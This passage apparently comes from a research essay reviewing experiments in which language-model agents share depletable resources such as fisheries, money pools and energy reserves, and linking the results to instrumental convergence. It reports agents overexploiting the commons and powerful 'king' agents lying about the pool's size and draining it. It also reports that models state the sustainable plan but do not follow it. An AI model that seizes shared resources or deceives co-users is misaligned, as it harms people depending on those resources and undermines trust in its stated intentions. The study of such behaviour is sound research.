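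Across this and two similar scenarios, the best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Most of the models never did. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out long-term effects. Selfishness alone does not explain the failures, because if the other four agents take 10 tons each, an agent that seizes the remaining 60 in the first month gets less than one that takes 10 a month for a year. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a newcomer with instructions to maximize its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell to 33 per cent.

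Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds, and what they leave doubles each round, up to $120. In the equal game, each can take up to $30 a round. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king can also lie about the size of the pool. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, in five runs per game:

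| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In surviving runs that Borah examined, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last, as we would expect of a patient owner from the turnpike result. The other kings mostly destroyed a pool that would have earned them more if they had preserved it. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. If the others take $45, a king that seizes the remaining $75 earns $25 once, while one that takes $15 earns $20 in every round.

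The models that failed knew the rules, but knowing the best plan was evidently not enough to make them follow it. In separate tests, all six models in the table chose the sustainable strategy over immediate extraction at least 92 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable extraction correctly, yet as king it emptied the pool almost at once.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the behavior of AI agents with calculated optimal plans. Four copies of a model shared an energy reserve that replenished itself, and each was instructed to maintain its own electricity supply. Each copy could draw on the reserve, contribute to it, store energy privately or reduce its own demand, but could not communicate with the others or see what they did. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve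 when demand did not exceed the fastest rate of replenishment.

When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, all three models drew too much. Within five to seven rounds, the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it replenishes fastest, which later left the agents worse off. Selfish optimizers with a discount factor of 0.95 would have sustained the reserve under the same conditions. The models looked more like impatient optimizers.

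Rules that agents write themselves can help them survive. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery could propose rules and vote on them, and the simulation enforced the results. When fish were abundant, self-government added 22.5 percentage points to the share of runs in which all five survived. The advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed them all.

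Most of the models named in these experiments are small or no longer among the strongest, and the games are short. The results are therefore better evidence that agents can be impatient than that future agents will be. A more capable agent might preserve a shared resource for longer and then take much of it at the end, as the GPT-4o and o3 kings did.

### The four claims when others can take the stock

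Agents accumulate first only if they can expect to keep enough of what they save. In Levhari and Mirman's fishery model, the agents still save, but less than a single owner would. If agents care only about the final outcome and can seize everything their rivals have, they may not accumulate at all. Secure private stores or credible threats can restore accumulation.

Agents with different goals can behave similarly, because what they take from a shared resource or seize from rivals is useful for many purposes. When seizure is possible, the mix of assets they converge on includes arms and depends on how exposed they are to seizure as well as on the technology. Differences in patience affect their behaviour from the first period.

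In Levhari and Mirman's fishery, the starting stock eventually stops mattering. In Sorger's games, the agents' expectations can matter more than their starting stock, and in a decisive contest a small initial lead can decide who wins. The number of periods the fishery spends far from the rivals' own turnpike is bounded. This bound doesn't apply to periods spent far from the efficient stock, because the rivals may keep the stock below that level forever.

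The loose form of instrumental convergence does not depend on agents reaching an efficient path. Agents that overfish, arm themselves or grab a shared stock early still want resources, and they may want them sooner than a patient planner would. People who depend on the same resources can therefore be worse off when the turnpike result fails than when it holds.
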